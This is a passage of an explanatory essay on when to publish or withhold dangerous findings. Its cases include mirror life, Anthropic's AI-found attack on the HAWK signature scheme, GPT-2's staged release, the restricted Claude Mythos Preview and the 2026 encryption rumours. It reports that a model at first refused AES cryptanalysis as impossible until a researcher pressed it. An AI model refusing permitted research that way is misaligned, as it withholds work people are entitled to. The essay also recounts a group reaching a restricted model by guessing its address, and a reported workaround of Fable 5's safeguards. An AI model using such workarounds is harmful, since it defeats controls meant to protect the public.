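In December 2024 Kate Adamala and other scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror organism would be made of the opposite versions. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, explains that mirror bacteria would have no natural predators and that immune systems might not work against them. The estimate was that somebody could create mirror life within 10 to 30 years.

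The scientists who warned about mirror organisms argued that nobody should create one unless new data dispelled the concerns, and they set up a fund to continue the discussion. The warning had to be public largely because this request needed to reach the people most likely to make one. They were well-meaning researchers in many countries, including some who had not yet entered the field, and a private letter could not have reached them all.

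The comparison of harms changes when one success could kill an enormous number of people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mirror organism would kill a billion people. If the warning interests one weapons programme that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, it adds 100,000 expected deaths. If a well-meaning laboratory also had a 1% chance of making one, and the warning halves that chance, it prevents 5 million expected deaths. The warning prevents far more expected deaths than it adds because most of the danger came from people who would stop if given a good reason. A warning about a capability that only a malicious person would want would not have this benefit.

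Governments responded quickly. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* describes how the British government held an expert meeting under its Chief Scientific Adviser in January 2025, and how Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations that September. Scientists also met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the hazard. These responses show that defenders noticed, but they don't show whether weapons scientists did, because a weapons scientist would not have responded publicly.

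*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* quotes Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, as saying that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". It also reports that he and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature. If Zhu is right, the warning is unlikely to help an attacker soon, because an attacker would have to do something that even the best laboratories cannot yet do. But it might still hold back useful work on mirror-image molecules. An early warning is also hard to check, because many of the risks will remain poorly understood unless mirror life is created, according to the record of the British meeting.

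### Publishing everything about HAWK

Anthropic chose the most detailed option in July 2026, when it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody was using yet. Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is authentic. HAWK's designers had entered it in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for schemes that would resist quantum computers.

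Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher. HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had exploited, and used it to make the search for a working key much smaller. For the smallest version of HAWK, which the designers had provided as a practice target, the expected work fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

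Anthropic released the mathematics and working code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code should recover a key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The code accepts only the practice version, and the full-size versions remain impractical to attack.

HAWK had no users, so attacks on it could do no harm, however much detail the paper gave and however many people read it. Anthropic had also sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, at least four weeks before publication. On 29 July, the day after publication, the designers confirmed the attack's main effect and withdrew HAWK, which NIST now lists as withdrawn. HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, and the obvious repairs, such as doubling its parameters, would have made it uncompetitive.

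Secrecy would probably not have lasted long anyway. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a symmetry of this kind would allow an attack. Van Gent thought in hindsight that only one modest step had been missing. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later the same week, though the announcement may have helped that person.

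The designers had received the attack privately, so they did not need the public details to withdraw. Everyone else needed them to check the claim, as an earlier attack on HAWK shows. On 25 June another team published a method that it thought would recover HAWK's keys in polynomial time, which would mean that larger keys gave much less protection than the designers had assumed. The team said that it had not yet tested its assumptions. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes how Saarinen tested them with the help of AI models. After two days, he found that the method succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a very small size and in none of 51 at twice that size, and he traced the problem to one of the assumptions. If the team had published only its conclusion, outsiders could not have found the mistake, and HAWK might have lost its reputation a month early because of a mistaken claim.

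The speed of this check is also a reason for caution about publishing outlines. Saarinen turned much of an advanced mathematics paper into running experiments with perhaps a few hundred prompts. A method that worked might have become an attack almost as fast. He is a professional cryptographer, so an amateur would do worse, but turning an outline into working code is getting easier. Publishing an outline and withholding the code may now delay an attack by days rather than the months it once did.

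Anthropic's account of how it got these results may be useful to more attackers than the HAWK attack, which relies on a symmetry specific to HAWK. Anthropic also described how it arranged the cooperating agents that found the attack, and printed the prompts from a related project on AES, the most widely used block cipher. The model at first refused to try, on the grounds that improving on earlier attacks was impossible, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for new ideas. Anyone could use the same persistence to look for attacks on ciphers that people rely on. Still, the prompts contain little besides encouragement, and most readers had no access to the model.

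Rivals and governments learned that a model could do this kind of research. In a message that Saarinen reproduces, Cong Ling, from the team behind the June attack, wrote to colleagues that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis. Anthropic pointed out that its results had no practical effect on today's computer systems, and asked how researchers should react if a model found a flaw that did affect them.

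### Reporting only that a model has crossed a line

The comparison of harms leaves out competitors, who may do damage without attacking anyone. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, point out that models with dangerous capabilities tend to be more capable in general. A company that reads a rival's test results may therefore learn that it is behind, and spend less on safety to catch up. Published results could also encourage states to invest in new weapons programmes. The paper cites a saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

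One suggestion is that developers tell each other only when a model has passed certain thresholds of dangerous capability. They would set these thresholds high to avoid revealing finer detail, and would wait until deployment to share more. They would report important alignment problems promptly, but describe the model's training only in general terms, unless a training method was causing the problem and others needed to avoid it.

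Suppose a company's successive models score 41, 48, 57 and 63 on a test of hacking ability. If the company publishes every score, rivals can see how fast its models are improving and guess when one will reach 70. If it reports only that a model has passed 60, rivals learn nothing from the first three models and only that the fourth scored above 60.

Reporting only that a model has crossed a threshold protects the company's lead better than it protects the public. If the valuable secret is that something is possible, the report gives it away. Defenders also hear nothing while the score climbs from 41 to 57, still below the threshold, when they could have been preparing. Setting a lower threshold for confidential reports to people who can respond, and a higher one for reports to rivals, would reduce this problem. The confidential reports would also have to include what to protect and how, because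 defenders can't learn that from the threshold alone.

Paul Christiano co-wrote the paper, although he argued the same year for publishing much more about what models can do. The two positions are partly compatible, because he mostly wanted outsiders to understand the models, whereas threshold reporting limits what developers tell each other before a release.

Anthropic's cryptography work in 2026 was far more open than this proposal. Eight days before the HAWK announcement, Anthropic and several universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. The Hacker News reports that five models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and 6 to 12 full-strength schemes in a harder group. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that others could train models on published tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic released the tasks to make it easier for others to study what language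 models can do in this field, which they could not do from a statement that a model had crossed a threshold.

### Telling defenders before the public

Developers are often not the people who would have to respond to a dangerous capability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to alert those responders to dual-use capabilities, which are useful for both good and harm. The proposal is based loosely on coordinated disclosure in software security, in which researchers tell those who can fix a weakness before they tell the public. An AI company, independent researcher or other party that found such a capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies able to act on them. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible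 before the information becomes public.

In effect, the proposal gives each audience a different level of detail. Defenders may see test results and even the method, while the public hears nothing at first and later perhaps only a general account. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an open-source biology tool becomes meaningfully better at helping to design pathogens, and reports to the coordinator would let governments follow its progress and develop countermeasures gradually.

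A manufacturer can fix a faulty router, but the analogy with software fails when no single organisation can fix the problem, as with models that are good at designing pathogens. DNA sellers could screen orders more carefully, health agencies could prepare treatments, and AI companies could restrict their models, but each of these would remove only part of the danger. O'Brien and colleagues found that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as deception by models.

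What people should report is also unclear. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said that current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little because they were unsure of legal protection. The paper's working definition comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

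Some researchers distrust the approach. Saarinen compares restrictions on what AI models will do in cryptography research with the US government's efforts to control cryptography in the 1990s, and thinks open science should resist control by companies and governments. A coordinator would decide who learns about a weakness, and the government it belonged to might want to exploit that weakness. Publication at least gives everyone the same chance to respond, although some are better able to do so.

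The HAWK disclosure followed a similar sequence without an official coordinator. Anthropic told the designers, shared advance copies with US government and industry partners, and then made the disclosure public. It was obvious whom to tell, and no users had to change anything. But a flaw in a cipher built into millions of devices would have had to stay private much longer, and many more people would have had to know about it, any of whom could have leaked it.

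### When a warning is too vague to use

Leaving out detail can make a warning useless to defenders. Hospital staff who read "AI may soon enable serious attacks on medical systems" can do little to prepare, while an attacker who reads it learns that medical systems may be worth targeting. A vague warning like this can therefore be worse than a more specific one.

Most defenders need to know whether they are affected, how urgent the problem is and what to do, rather than the method of attack. A router's owner can turn off remote access without knowing how the attack works, and a company choosing a signature scheme could have avoided HAWK without understanding lattices.

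The people who have to design the repair need to know the method of attack. If HAWK's team had been told only that the scheme was weak, they could not have worked out whether larger parameters would save it. There are usually few such people, so a warner can often tell them privately.

Sceptics are harder to satisfy. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to do what seemed possible in theory. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help make weapons. Urbina and Ekins could have partly answered her by working out which of their molecules a chemist could make, but that was the information they most wanted to avoid creating. The bioethicist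 Paul Root Wolpe thought they were right to stop once they had shown a potential threat.

A trusted intermediary can sometimes narrow this gap by examining the evidence in confidence and saying publicly whether it supports the warning. The reviewers of the toxic-molecule paper did part of this. They could check the withheld method but not whether the molecules would work, since nobody had made any.

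A private message also fails when the person giving the warning does not know who the defenders are. Urbina and Ekins could not have listed every company with a similar program, so they had to publish at least the idea. Their paper recommended steps that such companies could take without seeing any of the molecules, such as checking users' credentials and offering a program through an interface that limits its output.

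For each detail, a warner can try to name a defender who would act differently because of it. If that defender is a manufacturer the warner can contact, the warner can share the detail with them first. If no defender comes to mind, the warner should probably withhold the detail.

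## Withholding a result without advertising it

People can infer that a result is being withheld when publications on its topic stop. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that recent foreign science journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a popular account, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its own research and build a bomb.

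Flyorov understood the gap because he had co-discovered spontaneous fission in 1940, as the Nuclear Museum records, and knew that a finding like that would normally have drawn replies from abroad. But JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, points out that Stalin's pact with Hitler gave Americans a good reason to ignore a Soviet paper, whether or not they were building a bomb.

How much an observer can infer from a gap in publication depends on how likely the same gap would be if nothing were being withheld. Suppose Flyorov had put the chance of a secret bomb project at 10%. If such a project had an 80% chance of causing fission papers to disappear from the journals, and the war alone had a 4% chance, their absence should have raised his estimate to 69%. If the war alone had a 40% chance, his estimate should have risen only to 18%.

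Flyorov's inference was correct, but it probably made little difference to the Soviet bomb. Soviet physicists already had the idea. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), Maslov had urged military work on atomic energy a year earlier, citing research mostly published abroad. Spies also reported what Flyorov had inferred. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*, Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American bomb projects shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and these reports increased the Kremlin's interest in its own nuclear scientists. The army released Flyorov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western work. At most, the missing articles hastened a decision that the spies' reports would have led to anyway.

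### When suppression backfires

The best measurements of suppression backfiring come from China. On 29 September 2014, the government suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people there had been using freely. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) compares millions of individual online actions from before and after the block.

Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, summarises what happened after China blocked Instagram. About 53% of active Instagram users there, an estimated 8 to 16 million people, kept using it through evasion tools. One such tool, VPN Express, went from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China in a day. The tools also opened sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block, and the number of Twitter users who could be located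 there rose by about 30%.

The new Twitter users had not joined for forbidden politics. About 80% of the first accounts they followed were about entertainment or sport, yet within two days they were discussing the protests in Hong Kong as often as established users. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People used the tool to get their photographs back, but it also gave them access to everything else that was blocked.

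The block still worked on nearly half of Instagram's users. The older block on Twitter had worked far better, since only about 0.026% of Chinese internet users were on Twitter beforehand. Roberts told Stanford CIS in an interview that most people are impatient, so making information slightly harder to reach has a large effect on what they read. She thought visible censorship was different because it signals that the government has something to hide. Jansen and Martin list hiding the existence of censorship first among censors' tactics for avoiding outrage.

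This evidence applies better to withdrawing an AI model than to withholding one. People have no habits built around a model that was never on sale, so they won't go to any trouble to get it back. For an unreleased model, the signal of value is what matters. Hagenbach and Koessler (2017) analyse that signal as a game in *The Streisand effect*. Somebody has released a picture of a star, who knows whether it is embarrassing and can censor it. The public sees whether the star censors it, and searches harder the more embarrassing it expects the picture to be. Censorship makes each search less likely to succeed but gives people a reason to search. Hagenbach and Koessler show that if everyone is fully rational, the star will not censor a picture that is unlikely to be found.

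Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff. If 100 people look for an obscure picture and 90% find it, 90 people see it. Censorship might cut each searcher's chance to 30% but raise the number of searchers to 2,000, so 600 would see it. For a famous picture that 9,000 people are already looking for, the same censorship helps. Even if it attracts another 1,000 searchers, the number who see the picture falls from 8,100 to 3,000.

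An AI company's rivals usually can't search for a withheld model, but they can try to build their own. Withholding the model backfires if announcing the decision increases their effort more than lacking the model reduces it.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. Headlines called it too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages.

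Withholding the model gave others a reason to replicate it. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version from Brown University. They wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they were replicating the model because OpenAI had not released it and they wanted others to be able to build on it. They also argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, yet two master's students with no language-modelling experience had reproduced many of its results.

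Connor Leahy, a student who later co-founded Conjecture, described a separate attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. In an *Addendum*, he admitted that his model was not identical to OpenAI's and that he had made "several rookie mistakes" in evaluating it. He decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI.

Whether these replications count as harm caused by the announcement depends on what OpenAI would have done instead. If OpenAI had released the full model in February, nobody would have needed to replicate it, and anyone who wanted to misuse it could have started six months earlier. If OpenAI had said nothing, the students would have had no specific model to copy, but they would still have known that language models were improving quickly, since other groups had published systems such as BERT and Grover. Somebody would probably have released a comparable model within a year or so.

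When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. This does not show that the delay prevented misuse, because the smaller versions had been public for months and GPT-2's text may not have been good enough to be worth a criminal's time.

The delay also gave defenders little to do. They could study how to detect machine-written text, but they had no list of faults to repair before November. Looking back on the episode in 2024, Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, warned that it is hard to know how severe an imagined future risk will be. He called this a big problem for anyone using that risk to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024).

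### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a more concrete reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In a test that left out some of the Firefox browser's defences, it turned known flaws into working attacks 181 times, while the previous model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a working attack by morning.

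Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 others that maintain important software. They received up to $100 million in credits to use it. Anthropic gave the public a 244-page description of the model instead of access. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such a document for a model it wasn't selling.

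Anthropic could no longer stay completely silent by then, because the model's existence had leaked 11 days earlier through human error, as cyberwarrior76 recounts in *Project Glasswing & Claude Mythos Preview*, and the leaked drafts already warned of AI-powered attacks that could outpace defenders. But it could still have said much less, for example by confirming that the model existed and briefing its partners privately, without publishing how often the attacks worked.

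The restriction failed on the first day. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web, a small group on the chat service Discord that collects information about unreleased models apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for others. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group also used information leaked from Mercor, an AI training company. The group used the model regularly for about two weeks before the Bloomberg report appeared, but not for cyberattacks.

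This group would have been looking for unreleased models anyway, but the announcement may have helped it identify which model was worth pursuing. A spy service could have used the same route. Unlike this group, it would not have shown Bloomberg that it had access.

### Reproducing the findings with other models

Security researchers quickly tested whether Mythos Preview was as special as Anthropic had suggested. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws described in Anthropic's announcement and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight detected a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One also identified most of a subtle 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, but another classified the same code as robust.

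The test provides little evidence about what would have happened without the announcement, because Anthropic had told everyone which code to examine. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the models also received hints about what to look for. Fort acknowledged that he had not shown that small models could find and exploit the flaw unaided. When he gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, only one consistently recognised that it was safe. A tool that flags repaired code would overwhelm programmers with false reports. Fort also had an interest in concluding that the model matters less than the system around it, because he works for AISLE, which sells a competing system.

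A week after the announcement, AISLE went further in *System Over Model*. It released a free scanner that searches a whole codebase, and reported that the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw with a small model. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two freely downloadable models. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that result.

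The announcement clearly influenced this work. AISLE had been finding flaws with AI since mid-2025, including 15 in the encryption software OpenSSL, but it built its argument around Mythos and used Mythos to promote its scanner. Anyone can now use the scanner, including attackers. As with most security tools, whether that does more harm than good depends on who runs it first.

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic asked people to trust it while withholding the details. If the first claim also covers exploiting flaws, there is good evidence against it. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reported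 a step up, but in a field that was already improving rapidly.

### How rivals and China responded

Competitors reached similar abilities so soon that the announcement can't have been the main cause. AISI reports that, in the same month as Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made one of the largest jumps the institute had seen. A company can't plan and train such a model in a few weeks. On the day of the announcement, Willison noted that OpenAI's existing model already had a strong reputation for finding flaws and that stronger models were close.

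Models that anyone can download took longer. AISI estimated that the best of them in June trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai warned that its new GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay the public release by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. That was four months after Anthropic's announcement, long enough for a company to change its priorities. But four months also fits the gap that AISI had estimated, so attention isn't needed to explain the timing.

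One Chinese commentator, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, wrote that Anthropic wouldn't let people use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is". Another compared the arrangement to collecting protection money, a version of the complaint that AI warnings are advertising. Analysts at the consultancy IDC pointed out that Chinese software companies used many of the same vulnerable programs as Anthropic's partners but had no access to the model or its findings, so they would have to develop the technology themselves.

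Tulongfeng, a tool that the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 presented in June, is the clearest candidate for a project that Mythos inspired. The company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called it "China's version of Mythos", according to SC Media UK, citing Forbes. The Decoder quotes him as saying that it had flagged 3,432 flaws and that China "cannot afford to wait" for its models to catch up. He said those models were 20% to 30% behind in basic ability. Quartz (2026) reports that Reuters could not verify his claims.

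The dates suggest that Mythos was not the origin. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that 360 had already described AI as the "core engine" of its search for flaws, and SecurityWeek writes that an earlier system played an important role in 360's first-place finish at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking competition. Such a system takes longer to build than the two weeks that followed the Mythos press release. Mythos probably gave 360 a useful name for its product and a better sales pitch.

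The effect on the Chinese government may be larger. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cites a Bloomberg report from August that officials feared Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary use. A published restriction gives everyone it excludes a reason to want their own version. However, China was already trying to reduce its dependence on American technology, and releasing the model would have given Chinese hackers its capabilities immediately. Keeping Mythos off the market may also have slowed imitation because, as one commentator in ChinaTalk observed, rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use.

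### What the withholding achieved

The main benefit came from access to the model, which Anthropic could in principle have given without publicity. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. The benefit of the publicity is harder to measure. Anthropic wrote that the project had spurred many other organisations to check their own code with models already on sale. Those organisations had no access to Mythos, so a private briefing for the partners would not have reached them.

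Repairs were slower than discoveries. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain freely available software, and they had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Many of the reports were recent, and the true share repaired was probably higher because Anthropic thought it was missing some repairs. Still, a head start of a few months helps defenders only to the extent that they complete repairs in that time.

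In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project and predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to selected partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company's explanation that its safeguards were "now robust enough". Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity and some other dangerous subjects to an older model, and testers had found no general way around this in more than 1,000 hours.

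The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the safeguards were nearly ready on 2 June and Anthropic chose not to say so. Outsiders who had planned for a long restriction got nine weeks in total. Still, the public did not get everything Anthropic had withheld in April, because the safeguards were meant to keep the hacking ability out of general use.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the order gave no specific reason, but that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. This case is closer to the Instagram block, because hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model just after gaining it. It also shows how trying to suppress something can publicise it. The order revealed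 that somebody had probably found a weakness, and Anthropic's reply described the technique, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find, so the description probably did little harm.

Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5. In October it replaced the single group of Glasswing partners with three levels of access for security professionals. In June, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in downloadable models was making such restrictions irrelevant. That claim is too strong if a restriction only has to last until defenders have repaired their most important systems, but the progress is a good reason to doubt any plan that requires the restriction to last for years.

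### Choosing how to withhold

Silence works best for someone nobody expects to publish. An independent researcher who finds something dangerous can usually just leave it unpublished. A laboratory that publishes on a subject every month can't stop without creating the kind of gap that Flyorov noticed. It can make the gap less informative by continuing to publish harmless work on the subject. It can also adopt a standing rule of withholding dull results as well as dangerous ones, because refusing to comment only when it has something to hide gives it no protection. MIRI kept most of its research private as a matter of policy, so outsiders could infer little from its silence on any one topic.

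**Quiet restriction** means telling a few people who can act, without a public announcement. Anthropic did this when it sent its attack on HAWK to the scheme's designers a month before publication. Quiet restriction suits a flaw that one team can repair, but becomes unrealistic as the group grows. By Conjecture's arithmetic, 50 organisations that are each 99% reliable have about a 61% chance of all keeping a secret. With 200 organisations, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after June, the chance falls to 13%. Anyone who chooses this option should have a public statement ready, because they may need it at short notice.

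**Announced restriction** makes sense when there are too many defenders to contact privately and they need time to prepare. It also makes sense after a leak, when rumours would otherwise be the only source of information. As with any warning, the developer has to choose which details to publish. Anthropic published advice to install security updates faster, but it also published the Firefox score, which mostly helped competitors and sceptics. Developers who restrict access should also say what would end the restriction, so that defenders know roughly how long they have.

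The choice also depends on whether defenders can use the time gained. Anthropic's partners had flaws to repair, but most people could do little except wait during GPT-2's delay. If nobody can name the work that defenders will finish before the result comes out, announcing the restriction gives up the advantages of silence and achieves very little.

### Proving a result without revealing it

People are right to distrust a claim when its author withholds the evidence. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it knew of thousands of software flaws that it could not describe, because more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. Carlini and colleagues therefore published cryptographic commitments to some of them.

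A commitment fixes a document's contents without revealing them. The author runs the document through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Anthropic used a version of SHA-3 that produces 224 bits, or 56 characters. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string, but once the author publishes the document, anyone can hash it and check that the strings match. The author can't substitute another document, because finding two with the same string would take about 2^112 attempts. Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

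A hash commitment can give away a document whose contents are easy to guess. Suppose the document contains only the sentence "The flaw is in file 4,172", and the program has 10,000 files. An attacker can hash all 10,000 possible sentences in well under a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, people usually add a long random string to the document before hashing it, and reveal the string at the end. Anthropic's documents were full reports and working attacks, which nobody could guess word for word.

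The label beside a commitment can also reveal information. Anthropic's list included a "lock screen bypass" for a smartphone and a logic flaw in Linux. Readers learned from these labels that the flaws existed and roughly where, although the hashes revealed nothing about how the flaws worked.

A commitment proves very little until the author opens it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their hashes could be empty. The commitment lets them show later that they had the documents in April. That settles disputes about who found something first, but it doesn't help a sceptic who has to decide in April whether to worry. Outside examiners can help with that decision. By late May, independent security firms (and in a few cases Anthropic itself) had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

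A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a commitment by convincing a sceptic that a statement is true without revealing why. In a simple version, the sceptic issues random challenges that someone with the secret can always meet and a bluffer can meet only half the time. A bluffer's chance of passing 20 in a row is less than one in a million, and the answers reveal nothing about the secret except that the other person has it. In principle, a researcher could use this method to prove that they know an input that crashes a certain program, without disclosing it.

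The statement has to be precise enough for a computer to check, which rules out claims such as "our model would be dangerous in the wrong hands". Proofs about large programs can also take a lot of computing. And the statement usually has to name the program, so an attacker learns that the program has a flaw worth looking for.

Sometimes a simple test will do instead. If someone claims to have broken a digital signature scheme, a sceptic can create a new key pair, hand over only the public key and ask for a signature on a random sentence. A valid signature is strong evidence for the claim and need not reveal the method.

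These proofs make the attention hazard worse if the public sees them, because they confirm what was only a rumour. A researcher who only wants credit later can avoid this by giving an unlabelled hash to a trusted third party that records the date, and saying nothing until the repair is ready. A researcher who needs to persuade a particular company or government can give the proof only to them.

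## The encryption warnings of late 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US government warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption people use every day, but it did not name the affected systems. Anthropic had been able to publish everything about its attack on HAWK because nobody used HAWK, whereas the systems in the December warning were in use around the world. Rumours had also spread before anyone was ready to speak publicly.

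Public-key encryption lets anyone lock a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient's private key can unlock it. It is secure as long as working out the private key from the public one requires solving a mathematical problem that would take far too long.

Different schemes depend on different problems. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin gives a short history in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). RSA, the oldest practical scheme, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve schemes came later and use smaller keys. A big enough quantum computer could break both, so in 2024 NIST released "post-quantum" standards. The two relevant here, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, both rely on lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures.

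Much of the confusion that followed came from mixing up two sets of results:

| | Lattice papers | Unpublished findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What the public got | Full papers on 30 November | Confirmation on 2 December that they exist |
| What they concern | The problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some older cryptography in current use, not named |
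| Official view of the danger | No practical threat | No "immediate and widespread threat" |

### Five days of rumours

On Wednesday 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography, and predicted that some of the algorithms they found would break systems in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, which includes a timeline of the episode, thinks that a lot of the early talk came from people misinterpreting Aaronson. But the post can't have started the rumours, because Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, wrote on 1 December that they had been building for two weeks. Aaronson's prediction turned out to be close to the truth, unlike most of the rumours.

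Anthropic had meanwhile shown its lattice results privately to several cryptographers, a sensible precaution that nonetheless led to more speculation. Over the weekend an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that the site listed 21 experts from institutions such as MIT and Stanford and had a placeholder page for their statement, which had not yet been published.

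People assumed that so many eminent cryptographers would not have gathered over something minor. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, found it ironic that the announcement of a group formed to give measured guidance had fuelled the speculation. The placeholder page drew attention much as in the Streisand effect, because readers could see that somebody was holding something back but not whether it was serious. The group could have avoided this by publishing its website and statement together. It would also have attracted less notice if it had already spent a year reviewing unremarkable results.

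On Sunday 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted a hash of its title. He had not added a random string to the title before hashing it, and a title is easy to guess because it is short and uses the field's usual vocabulary. By 7:10 the next morning somebody had reversed the hash and revealed the title.

The most alarming rumour was that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Elon Musk said he had heard it "from a few people". On Monday morning Germany's Federal Office for Information Security announced that its experts were "intensively reviewing" the claim, which was false. Checking it was reasonable, but the announcement gave the rumour new credibility. Tangermann's own headline presented the check as a warning from the agency that RSA "may have been cracked". The agency could have checked quietly,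 and would then have had to explain itself only if the claim proved true.

People who knew more had trouble correcting the rumour without starting another. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi correctly wrote that the result did not concern RSA, but he also confirmed that a result existed by saying he had seen it and calling it "very significant".

### The lattice papers

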